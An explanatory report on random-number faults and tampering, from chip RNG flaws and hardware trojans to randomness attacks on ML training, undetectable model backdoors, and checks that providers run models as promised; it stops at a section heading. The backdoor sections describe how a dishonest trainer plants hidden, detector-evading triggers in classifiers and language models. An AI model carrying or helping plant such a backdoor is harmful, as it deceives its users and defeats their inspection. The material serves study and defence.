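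Programs that used RDSEED directly were at risk, but Linux's own generator was probably safe. Jason Donenfeld, who maintains it, calculated in reply to Price that it draws 768 bits from RDSEED before it first supplies random numbers to a program. Even if 10% of those bits were worthless and Linux had no other source of entropy, 688 would be left, and the generator needs only 256.

The developer Thiago Macieira told Donenfeld (2025) in November that he would remove direct use of the hardware instructions from his software. Donenfeld had assured him that heavy use could not exhaust the kernel's generator, an old worry that no longer applied.

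Donenfeld also pointed out that RDRAND could be hiding a similar fault, even though Price's tests had found nothing wrong with it. Price could see the zeros from RDSEED because nothing had disguised them, but the chip passes everything through a PRNG before RDRAND returns it. If part of that PRNG's secret key consisted of zeros, Donenfeld wrote, "we probably wouldn't notice".

### Changes that inspection cannot see

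If a manufacturing fault can stay hidden this way, so can sabotage. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip, and any of the companies that make, package and ship chips could introduce one. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) studied how small such a change could be, using a design based on the generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors.

Inspectors usually look for trojans by photographing a chip's layers under an electron microscope and comparing them with the original design. This reliably reveals extra wires and transistors. Becker and colleagues instead altered some of the existing transistors by changing only their dopants, the traces of other elements that give each part of a transistor its electrical properties. The layers that inspectors normally compare therefore still matched the design.

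The altered generator still produced 128-bit numbers, but each one depended on far fewer random bits. With only 32 random bits, the output passed NIST's statistical tests, and the generator passed the self-test that runs whenever the chip starts. A saboteur who knew about the change would have to try only 2³² possibilities, which takes a little over an hour at a million per second.

The researchers did not alter a real Intel chip, and they noted in 2013 that nobody had yet found a hardware trojan outside academic research. They thought the main practical obstacle was learning enough about a chip's design and test procedure. In 2014, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can detect altered dopants after all. But this inspection destroys the chip, as Becker and colleagues note of optical inspection in general, so inspectors can check only a few samples and never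 the chip that a customer will use.

Another defence is to let users see the raw output of the chip's entropy source. Metzger (2013) called for this on a cryptography mailing list as soon as Becker and colleagues' work appeared. He wrote that he did not distrust the engineers, but did not want to have to trust every individual in a long supply chain. Raw output would help expose a faulty source, as it did with Zen 5. It would not expose a trojan like Becker's, which alters the later processing, unless users could also repeat that processing.

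### Mixing several sources

The Linux developers avoid depending on any single source of randomness, so they don't have to determine which sources are good. The kernel combines the processor's random numbers with other inputs, such as the timing of disk activity and key presses, and a seed saved from the previous session.

A one-bit example shows why this works. Suppose one source supplies a fair coin toss and another always supplies 1. Combining them with XOR flips every toss, but the result is still fair, so the broken source adds no randomness and does no harm. Real generators use hash functions to combine longer inputs, but the principle is the same.

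Mixing sources protects against a bad one only if it is independent of the good ones. A malicious source that could read the other inputs and set its own value last could cancel them out. A trojan in the processor is better placed to do this than a separate device, because the same chip runs the mixing code. But the trojan would have to detect that code and respond to it, which requires a much more elaborate change than weakening one generator.

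Mixing also fails when every source lacks entropy at the same time, as Heninger and colleagues found in devices that had just started up. It also depends on the software that does the mixing. Debian's machines had plenty of entropy available, but the line of code that added it to the pool had been disabled.

### Finding faults from outside

Unlike Dual EC's backdoor, most of these faults left traces in the output that outsiders could recognise.

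| Case | What the fault left in the output | What someone needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Debian, 2006–2008 | Repeated keys | A few hundred keys of the same kind |
| Network devices, 2012 | Repeated keys and shared primes | Keys from many devices |
| Taiwan's smart cards, 2013 | Shared primes and repetitive bit patterns | Keys from many cards |
| ROCA, 2017 | A restricted set of remainders | One public key |
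| Zen 5, 2025 | Too many zeros | Many values from one processor under load |
| Dual EC | Nothing that reveals the backdoor | The trapdoor key |

A generator with too little entropy has few possible outputs, so its outputs eventually repeat for everyone who uses it. Dual EC's weakness is in its constants. It starts from a full-sized secret state, and its outputs do not repeat in practice.

A deliberate weakness that reduces entropy can still produce repeated outputs. The generator that Becker and colleagues altered has only 2³² possible outputs when it depends on 32 random bits. By the same formula as for the Debian keys, a tester would have an even chance of finding a repeated 128-bit number after about 77,000 outputs. NIST's statistical tests missed the change because they check for patterns in the bits, not for repeated 128-bit numbers. But checking for repeats quickly becomes impractical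 as the number of random bits grows. With 64 bits, a tester would need about 5 billion outputs for the same chance.

Outsiders could make most of these comparisons because public keys are meant to be public. Heninger and colleagues could collect millions of them without any manufacturer's permission, and Taiwan published its citizens' keys in a database. If a generator had supplied only secret values, such as the keys for individual connections, it could have had the same faults, and no one outside the device could have compared its output.

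## What happens if the randomness used to train or test a model is tampered with?

Outsiders found most of the faulty generators above by comparing public keys. They have much less to compare in machine learning, because developers rarely publish the billions of random numbers a large model starts from, and most users see only the finished model or its answers.

In a February 2026 survey, Prabhu and colleagues list the stages of machine learning that depend on random numbers, and what an attacker who controlled those numbers might achieve:

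| Stage | What the random numbers decide | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the data | Which examples the developer keeps for testing | Lower accuracy, missing groups |
| Order of training | Which examples the model sees together, and when | Slower training, lower accuracy or a backdoor |
| Augmentation | How the software crops, rotates or recolours training images | A backdoor that leaves overall accuracy unchanged |
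| Initial weights | Where training starts | Slower training, lower accuracy |
| Dropout | Which parts of the network the software switches off at each step, so that the model does not rely too much on any of them | Worse results for chosen categories |
| Privacy noise | What the software adds to hide individual people's data | Exposure of private training data |
| Robustness tests | How the tester disturbs the inputs | False guarantees |

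Researchers have published attacks that tamper with the randomness used in training order, data augmentation, initial weights, dropout and robustness tests. These attackers have to control the random numbers, since predicting the order of the training examples does little harm. But an attacker only has to predict the noise added to protect privacy, because they can then subtract it.

### Generators and seeds in the main frameworks

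Developers rarely write their own generators. They use the ones in frameworks, which are software libraries for building and training models. Prabhu and colleagues found no common practice among them:

| Framework | Default generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on ordinary processors, Philox on graphics processors | The operating system's random numbers, or the clock on 32-bit Windows |
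| TensorFlow | Philox | The operating system's random numbers |
| JAX | ThreeFry | None: the user must supply one |
| Keras, which runs on top of other frameworks | That of the framework underneath | The fixed text "global_seed" |
| TensorFlow's version of Keras | TensorFlow's | A number from 1 to 1 billion (about 30 bits) |
| NumPy, a library for numerical work | PCG64 | The operating system's random numbers |
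| scikit-learn | NumPy's | NumPy's |

None of these generators is cryptographically secure. Someone who sees enough output from the Mersenne Twister, for example, can work out its internal state. This hardly matters for most of the uses in the first table, and a predictable seed can even help. JAX makes users supply the seed so that they can repeat an experiment exactly.

### Privacy noise that an outsider can subtract

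Differential privacy hides exact values by adding random noise to published results. Suppose the true number is 40, the noise is 3, and the system publishes 43. An outsider who cannot predict the noise learns only roughly what the true number was, but one who can recompute the noise can subtract it and recover the 40. The noise must therefore come from a secure generator with a secret seed.

Prabhu and colleagues examined six libraries that add such noise and found that only Opacus and Diffprivlib offer cryptographically secure random numbers. Opacus, which works with PyTorch, leaves this option off by default because it slows training. The option also depends on a library that nobody has updated since 2021 and that takes extra effort to use with current versions of PyTorch. The other four, TensorFlow Privacy, JAX Privacy, FedML and TensorFlow Federated, offer no secure generator.

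TensorFlow Federated supports federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. It takes the seed for its privacy noise from the server's clock. A participant who can place the server's starting time within a 10-second window, at a precision of one microsecond, is left with 10 million possible seeds:

log₂(10,000,000) ≈ 23 bits

That is more than the 15 bits of randomness in a typical Debian key, but still few enough to try every possible value. The participant could then remove the noise and might reconstruct other people's training data. The survey gives this as a worked example and reports no case of anyone doing it. Before publishing, the researchers told the developers about the weaknesses they had found.

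The frameworks' own tests mostly check that the same seed gives the same numbers and that those numbers fall within the expected range. To the researchers' knowledge, no framework they studied runs a full set of statistical tests on its generators or reports the results. A few check whether some of their random numbers follow the right distribution, but PyTorch does this only for a module that none of its machine-learning functions uses.

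Neither more statistical testing nor a privacy audit would have exposed the clock-based seed. Statistical tests would miss it because the noise it produces has the right distribution. Privacy auditing tools check whether a method's results reveal too much about one person's data, but they cannot check whether an outsider could reproduce the noise. Prabhu and colleagues ran one such tool, DeltaSiege, on Opacus 60 times with the secure generator and 60 times with the ordinary one, with protection against rounding errors switched on. It reported 36 privacy violations with the secure generator and 32 with the ordinary one.

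### RNGGuard and what it costs

Prabhu and colleagues also built a defence called RNGGuard and tried it on PyTorch and Opacus. It searches a framework's source code for every function that uses random numbers, directly or through another function. While a program runs, it can replace unsafe calls with versions seeded by the operating system and switch privacy noise to a secure generator. Alternatively, it can test the numbers as the program draws them and warn if they do not fit the expected distribution. Developers only have to load RNGGuard at the start of their program.

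Replacing the calls adds fairly little time. In ordinary training, one pass through the training data took 22 seconds instead of 15. In training with privacy noise, it took about 16.5% longer. Testing the numbers adds much more time. With testing, a pass took 132 seconds in ordinary training. For private training, the paper gives an overhead of 650% in one place and 938% in another, where the time rose from 55 to 571 seconds. Letting training continue during the tests reduced the time from 571 seconds to 374, and testing only every tenth batch of numbers reduced it to 108.

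The tests are also weak. Each one uses only 100 values and gives a warning if a sound generator would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. A sound generator will therefore trigger a false alarm in about 1 test in 100, and a subtle change is unlikely to show up in so few values. Replacing the generator takes fewer resources and protects better, since it does not depend on recognising bad output.

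RNGGuard did not reduce the trained model's accuracy in a test. After 25 passes through the data, a model trained with RNGGuard reached 21.4% accuracy, compared with 21.1% without it. This is only weak evidence that RNGGuard doesn't harm training, because guessing would score 10% on this task, and a model that has learned so little has little accuracy to lose.

RNGGuard protects developers from flaws in their own tools, but it does not protect customers from a dishonest developer, who can leave it out.

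### False certificates of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Randomised smoothing is a popular way to certify that no such change exists within a certain distance of an input. The tester adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common answer. If p is a cautious estimate of how often that answer appears, the certified distance is

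R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, an answer that appears 90% of the time gives R = 0.32, and one that appears 99% of the time gives R = 0.58.

The formula is valid only if the noise follows the bell curve. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) studied what happens when an attacker controls the generator that supplies the noise. They certified a model's answers on 500 small photographs, using 10,000 noisy copies of each, and compared the distances with and without tampering.

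Their crudest method swapped the bell curve for another distribution. With one such replacement, the number of correct answers fell from 374 to 140, which any user would notice. They then made small changes to the output of NumPy's default generator, which distorted the noise without lowering accuracy much. Three of these versions show the trade-off between effect and concealment:

| Altered noise | Certificates that overstated the distance by at least half | Largest overstatement | Result of a standard test for the bell curve, with 5,000 values |
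|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly lopsided | 28% | 81 times | Caught |
| Slightly lopsided | 9% | 18 times | Caught |
| Slightly too concentrated near zero | 7% | 6 times | Passed |

Even overstating the certified distance by half is dangerous. Dahiya and colleagues cite earlier work on a larger set of photographs, which found a 17% chance of an adversarial example within 1.5 times the certified distance and a 53% chance within twice that distance.

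Three of the tests in NIST's standard randomness suite, including one that compares the number of ones and zeros, detected both subtly altered generators, but only with far more data than NIST's 100-bit minimum for these tests. Pass rates dropped significantly only above 100,000 bits. With a million bits, the two generators passed the comparison of ones and zeros in only 299 and 309 of 1,000 runs, whereas NIST expects a good generator to pass at least 980.

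NIST's tests miss the attack only when the sample is small, although the abstract states that they "fail to detect" it. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, so certifying one photograph used about 31 million noise values. Those contain roughly 2,000 times as many bits as the million that were enough to expose the tampering, so a tester would have had plenty of data. Dahiya and colleagues object that the full NIST suite takes hours, which is too slow for a continuous check. They want official tests for the distributions that machine learning uses, with suitable sample sizes.

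A user who has the model can also repeat the certification with noise from a different generator. If the first certificate was false, the two runs will give different distances.

### Backdoors that come from the training randomness

Repeating a test with clean random numbers does not help if the trainer used bad ones to build the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can find a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that makes the model approve it. The company could sell these changes to applicants.

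"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as two procedures. The first is a dishonest training procedure that returns a model and a key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the dishonestly trained model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. This is the same test that defines a secure PRNG, applied to models instead of strings of bits.

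The strength of the guarantee depends on what the program can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the program can't detect it by submitting inputs and looking at the answers. It is white-box undetectable if the program can't detect it even with the complete model, including every weight.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The backdoor checks each input for a digital signature that only the key holder can produce. Someone without the key cannot make new altered inputs, even after seeing existing ones. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as nearly all cryptography does. However, an inspector who reads the weights might notice the signature check, because the construction does not hide it.

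The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Its main case is a method from 2007 called Random Fourier Features, which classifies an input x by the sign of a sum:

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

The software draws the values g and b at random and never changes them. Training adjusts only the weights w.

A dishonest trainer can follow this method exactly, with the customer's own data, and alter only how it draws the random values g. These values look like ordinary bell-curve noise to any efficient program. But the key holder can change an input so that every cosine switches sign. The sum then switches sign, whatever weights the training produced, and the model gives the opposite answer. The customer cannot detect the tampering even if the trainer hands over the model, the training data and the random numbers.

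The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple neural network with one hidden layer, assuming that nobody can efficiently find a hidden cluster of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

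The result for Random Fourier Features has several weaknesses from an attacker's point of view:

- The key works by adding the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change learns the key.
- The paper leaves open whether the backdoor would survive further training.
- The key may give its owner no special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

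Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the backdoor is hidden, but did not analyse how well an attacker could succeed without the backdoor. That gap matters a great deal for the comparison with Dual EC, whose trapdoor key gives its owner an ability that nobody else has.

### A working version in ordinary software

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues examined whether this backdoor required specialised cryptographic software. They reported building it with two standard Python libraries instead. One author lists an NSA email address.

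The backdoored model was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The key changed the model's answer for 87% of inputs at first, and for more than 99% after the researchers corrected how their program chose one parameter. They then ran six statistical tests, three on the random values in the model and three on its behaviour, and found no significant difference from a clean model in any of them.

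These results show that the mechanism works, but they are weak evidence that it is hard to detect. To check that their tests were not too weak, the researchers reran them on two clean models and again found no difference. This shows that the tests do not raise false alarms, but it does not show that they could detect a backdoor. The argument that the backdoor is undetectable still depends on the lattice assumption, which the study did not examine. The study's largest inputs had 128 numbers each, and the researchers do not claim that the lattice problem is hard at that size.

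The changes to the inputs were also large. A random change made with a false key flipped the model's answer for about 49% of inputs, so a change of that size was enough to make the answers close to random. The real key flipped answers reliably, but an attacker who could retry would not have needed it.

Collins and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives further training, or whether an investigator who chose each query based on earlier answers could expose it. They also point out that if the system logs its inputs, the same change may recur in otherwise unrelated entries, a risk for the attacker that the theorem does not cover.

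### What is proved for deep networks and language models

The 2022 white-box theorem applies to models with one hidden layer and random values that training never changes. Modern image and language models have many layers, and developers normally train all of them. Three later papers extend the theory in different ways, each with its own restrictions.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deep networks in July 2026. As in the 2022 theorem, the dishonest trainer changes only how it draws the random numbers in the first layer. Their theorem applies under three conditions:

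- The first layer condenses the input with a fixed table of random numbers that training never changes.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of an image.

The key gives its owner a different kind of control than in the loan example. The owner can turn any input into another that the model treats as almost identical, which could produce a false match in a security system. Under the lattice assumption, nobody without the key can find two inputs that the model treats as anywhere near that similar. In tests on small random tables, the pairs made with the key were hundreds of millions of times closer than the best pairs found by three other methods.

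This backdoor is hidden even from an investigator with unlimited computing power. If the first layer condenses n numbers into m, the best possible test has an advantage of roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Condensing a million numbers into a thousand would give about 3%. But the researchers' demonstration, on pictures of clothing, condensed 784 numbers into 256, which gives 57%, so the theorem guarantees little at that size. They leave the exact figure to future work. The guarantee also doesn't cover their tests on small tables, where they made the backdoor so strong that a statistical difference must exist. They think it plausible that no efficient test could find that difference.

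Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, tested models closer to those people use. They planted backdoors in three kinds of image classifier that had already been trained, including a vision transformer, which has a design similar to a language model's. On one standard set of photographs, the backdoors worked at least 93% of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0.

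This attacker edits the finished weights instead of the training randomness. The proof also compares the backdoored model with a clean copy that has random noise added, not with the original. Someone who had the original file would immediately see that the weights had changed. The backdoored models were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which a careful user might notice. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noise-added copy is harmless, so a detector that rejected it would be raising a false alarm. That is reasonable for a model from an unknown source, but a user who can get a trusted copy can much more easily check the model by comparing the two files.

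The main result for language models is in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). It covers white-box detection but depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that scrambles a program's code to hide how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as "far from practical". They add that even the models without backdoors must contain scrambled programs, which ordinary language models do not.

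None of these papers settles whether someone who controls only the random numbers can plant an undetectable backdoor in a normally trained language model.

### How the model backdoor compares with Dual EC

Goldwasser and colleagues mention Dual EC only briefly, but the two backdoors have similar parts:

| | Dual EC | Backdoored Random Fourier Features |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer chooses | The points P and Q | The random values g |
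| The secret | The number d, with P = dQ | A fixed change to the input |
| What the owner of the secret does | Observes about one block of output | Submits an altered input |
| What the owner gains | The generator's later output | Control over the model's answer |
| Why inspection fails | An honest and a dishonest Q are equally likely to be any point | The values differ from honest ones, but no efficient program can tell, if the lattice assumption holds |
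| Reach of one secret | Every product with the same points | One model and its copies |
| Can others do the same without the secret? | No, as far as anyone knows | Yes, according to Bogdanov and colleagues |
| What a single use reveals | Nothing, because the owner only listens | The key, to anyone who sees the input before and after |

Use of a model backdoor may be easier to detect than use of Dual EC's trapdoor. The backdoor's owner has to submit an input to the model, which a log may record, whereas the holder of Dual EC's trapdoor key can listen to traffic without leaving any sign on the victim's machine.

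With both Dual EC and a model, the customer can check everything except where the random-looking numbers came from. Dual EC's designer could have removed the doubt by publicly deriving Q from a hash. A customer who wants the same assurance about a model has to control or verify far more numbers.

### Remedies

Computer scientists have developed ways for a trainer to prove that it ran a particular algorithm on particular data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof does not rule out their white-box backdoor, because the dishonest trainer really does run the right algorithm on the right data. The proof has to cover the random numbers as well, and they suggest three ways to do this:

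- The customer supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that it drew them honestly.
- Several servers generate them together, using a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest.

The last option is called coin-flipping. The servers combine their random numbers, much as the Linux kernel mixes several sources. Each server has to commit to its number before any of them reveals one, so that a dishonest server can't choose its number after seeing the others.

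Untampered random numbers help only if the trainer uses them. Juniper's firewalls contained an approved generator that never ran, and a trainer could likewise accept a customer's random numbers and ignore them. The customer therefore needs proof that the trainer used them, and producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious problem, which is that their remedy is much harder to apply when the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise and has no fixed procedure to check against. The remedy suits a customer who has chosen a training method and only wants to rent computing power.

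A customer can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by training the model a little further. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can build any neural network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, leaves it unchanged. Most natural versions of their signature-based backdoor have this property. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training weakened their backdoor in some cases but not reliably.

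Another method is to add a little random noise to many copies of each input and average the model's answers, much as in randomised smoothing. This cancels any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows how much noise the customer will add can design the backdoor to need a bigger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. The noise also has to come from a generator that the customer trusts.

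More recently, researchers have looked for guarantees that do not depend on the size of the change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a customer can sometimes remove every backdoor from a model using only its answers. Their method for cleaning a whole model assumes that a few simple wave patterns account for most of the correct answers. They also give more efficient methods that protect only the inputs the customer cares about.

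## Can anyone check that a model was run as promised?

A model with no backdoor can still give bad answers if its provider runs it incorrectly. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers, and some suspected the company of secretly lowering quality to save money. Anthropic replied that it never lowers quality because of demand, and traced the complaints to three separate faults in how it ran the models.

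### Three faults at Anthropic

These details come from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and from a company status notice that Willison (2025) quotes:

| Fault | Models affected | When |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, reaching 16% of requests in the worst hour |
| Wrongly configured servers corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August to 2 September |
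| A compiler error affected the choice of candidate tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks in late August and early September |

The compiler error most resembles the faults in random number generators. Claude's software used a fast, approximate version of top-k to narrow the choice to the most likely tokens. A compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a particular chip, mistranslated this step for Google's AI chips, called TPUs. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this stopped the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens.

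In the earlier example, three tokens have probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If the fault removes the first, the sampler picks the second 73% of the time and the third 27%. The program keeps running, and both tokens may look reasonable in context.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company's internal checks missed the problems at first, and that it identified them only after many users had complained. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous monitoring. Mike Hearn, commenting on Hacker News, pointed out that the company's test for the compiler error only printed the model's outputs. Such a test cannot fail automatically, so someone has to read the outputs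 and notice that they are wrong.

Faults of this kind are common in software that runs language models. *Ekka* (2026) describes 90 "silent errors" in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source examples. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 929 bugs in five such programs. More than 35% of the bugs caused problems other than crashes, such as wrong outputs or programs that stopped responding.

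### One model, many providers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so any provider can sell access to them. When Moonshot tested how well providers ran Kimi K2, some achieved only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation, according to Karvonen and colleagues. The test concerned tool calls, in which a model uses another program to do something, such as search the web. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends each provider an official set of prompts, then compares when the model calls a tool, and what the call contains, with the behaviour of Moonshot's own service.

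A provider can get a low score without cheating. A chat template sets the rules for turning a conversation into the text the model reads, and an outdated one can change the model's behaviour even when the weights are correct. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises people who run Kimi K2 to use versions with updated templates.

In 2026 Moonshot released a broader set of six tests along with its K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many odd benchmark scores that users had reported to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot also found a stark difference between its own service and an outside provider's on one benchmark, and further testing showed that such differences were widespread. One of the six tests requires long answers, because short ones can hide errors caused by compressing the model. The whole set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors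 each, so a customer can run it only occasionally. Moonshot's results also need independent confirmation, because the company competes with the providers it tests.

### Why running a request again does not settle the matter

Giving the same request to a trusted copy of the model and comparing the answers is an unreliable check, because the answers often differ even when both copies are run as promised. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers. The test always took the most likely token, so random sampling could not explain the differences.

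The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times. But it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it rounds 100.8 up.

Providers process many customers' requests together in a batch. *Detent* (2026) explains that how the software groups additions depends on the batch, so other customers' requests can change the last digits of a model's logits. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

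Sharing a seed doesn't remove these differences. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr replayed honest answers from four models using the original seeds (*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, 2026). Only 0.4% to 1.75% of the tokens differed, but 41% to 87% of the answers contained at least one different token. A checker who insisted on identical answers would accuse many honest providers.

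Batch-invariant software makes outputs repeatable by adding numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one version. In one of its tests, 50 trials gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode but one in the new mode. The new mode was about 34% slower on average. A busy server could lose more speed, because one request can slow down the others. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the server's total speed fell by 56%.

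The overhead has fallen since then. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a Chinese company's model, calls the overhead of batch-invariant text generation negligible, and *Detent* reports nearly normal speed.

However, fixing the order of additions on one machine does not guarantee that another machine will produce the same results. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) notes that results can also change with the hardware or software environment. If the checker and the provider use the same chips and the same batch-invariant software, they can test whether their outputs are identical. A customer comparing several providers needs a check that tolerates small differences.

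### What each check requires

Researchers have proposed five main kinds of check, which make different demands on the provider and the checker:

| Check | What the provider must supply | Does the checker need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | Ordinary answers | Yes, or answers from a trusted copy |
| Activation fingerprints | A short summary of the model's internal calculations | Yes |
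| Zero-knowledge proof | A mathematical proof | No |
| Trusted hardware | A statement signed by the chip | No |
| Replay with a shared seed | Answers produced with a known seed | Yes |

A statistical comparison needs the least cooperation from the provider. The checker collects many answers from the service and from a trusted copy, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same model. According to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026), a method called model equality testing detected a range of distortions with a median power of 77.4%, using an average of ten samples per prompt. Power is the probability that a test detects a real change, so in a typical case this test would miss it almost a quarter of the time.

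A provider can also run the wrong model and still match the expected statistics. Karvonen and colleagues tried a simple test that measured how likely the provider's tokens were, on average, under the trusted copy. When they adjusted a compressed model's sampling settings to match the expected average, the test did little better than guessing.

If the weights are secret, a customer can only compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. This may show that something has changed, but not whether the service ever ran the advertised model. It also cannot show whether a bill is correct, which matters when customers pay for reasoning they cannot see.

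Activation fingerprints give the checker more information. Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to its logits. In Activation-DiFR, the version that Karvonen and colleagues designed, the provider condenses thousands of these numbers into a few by multiplying them by a random table. The checker puts the same text through a trusted copy, condenses its activations with the same table and compares the results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. (This kind of compression, also called quantisation, stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which makes a model cheaper to run but less accurate.)

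A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could get the text some other way and then run the right model on it to produce valid fingerprints. This would save little money, so it is more useful to someone who wants to control the answers than to someone who wants to cut costs.

### Proofs without the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it ran a model correctly without revealing the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. It then proves that each answer came from the model it committed to, and the customer checks the proof.

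These proofs are slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Another takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. If every token needed its own pass, the second system would take more than 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer.

Newer systems can be much faster. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) cites one that takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a fast server takes to process a prompt. Song also notes that earlier systems prove the result of a simplified model that uses whole numbers. Providers run models with rounded decimals, so an honest answer may not match the simplified model's, and the provider then cannot prove it.

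Providers can reduce the computation needed for proofs by proving only part of the work. *IMMACULATE* (2026) argues that a provider gains from cheating only if it cheats on a substantial share of requests, so proofs for a small random sample are enough. Song applies the same idea within a single answer. The provider commits to a record of the whole calculation, and a random draw then decides which pieces it must prove. Each piece must be correct to within the rounding error expected from the provider's software.

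If a fraction σ of the work is bad, the probability that k random samples all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ

By default, Song's system aims to catch a provider that does at least half of the work wrongly. With 105 samples, such a provider escapes detection on any one attempt with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The system needs this many samples because the provider can change its record and try again with a new draw. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion. The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in all. If an outsider supplies the seed for the draw, which limits the number of attempts, Song uses only 153 samples, though with a weaker guarantee.

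This design may fail to catch a provider that does just under half of the work wrongly, a weakness Song openly acknowledges. Lowering this tolerance to a tenth of the work requires 2,073 samples. Proving is also still slow for everyday use. It took 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. That test used a faster version of the software, which Song has not yet proved keeps the model's details secret.

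A valid proof also depends on what the provider committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes how a provider can produce such a proof with weights that require far less computation than the declared model suggests.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it has loaded. A customer can check the signature without seeing the weights.

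Song objects that this only moves the trust to the chip's manufacturer. Customers have to trust the manufacturer's secret keys and firmware, and trust that the chip doesn't leak information through side effects such as timing. The Infineon and AMD faults show that this trust can be misplaced. The method also works only on chips that support it. Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and according to Song, neither supports it.

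An attestation also identifies the program a chip is running but doesn't show that the program works correctly. Anthropic's compiler error could have occurred on a chip that accurately reported its software.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a more demanding use of trusted hardware. The provider records the model's intermediate results for each request. The customer then chooses some blocks of the model, recomputes them inside the hardware's sealed area and compares the results with the record. This checks the calculation itself, but the customer still has to trust the chip.

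### Token-DiFR: replay with a shared seed

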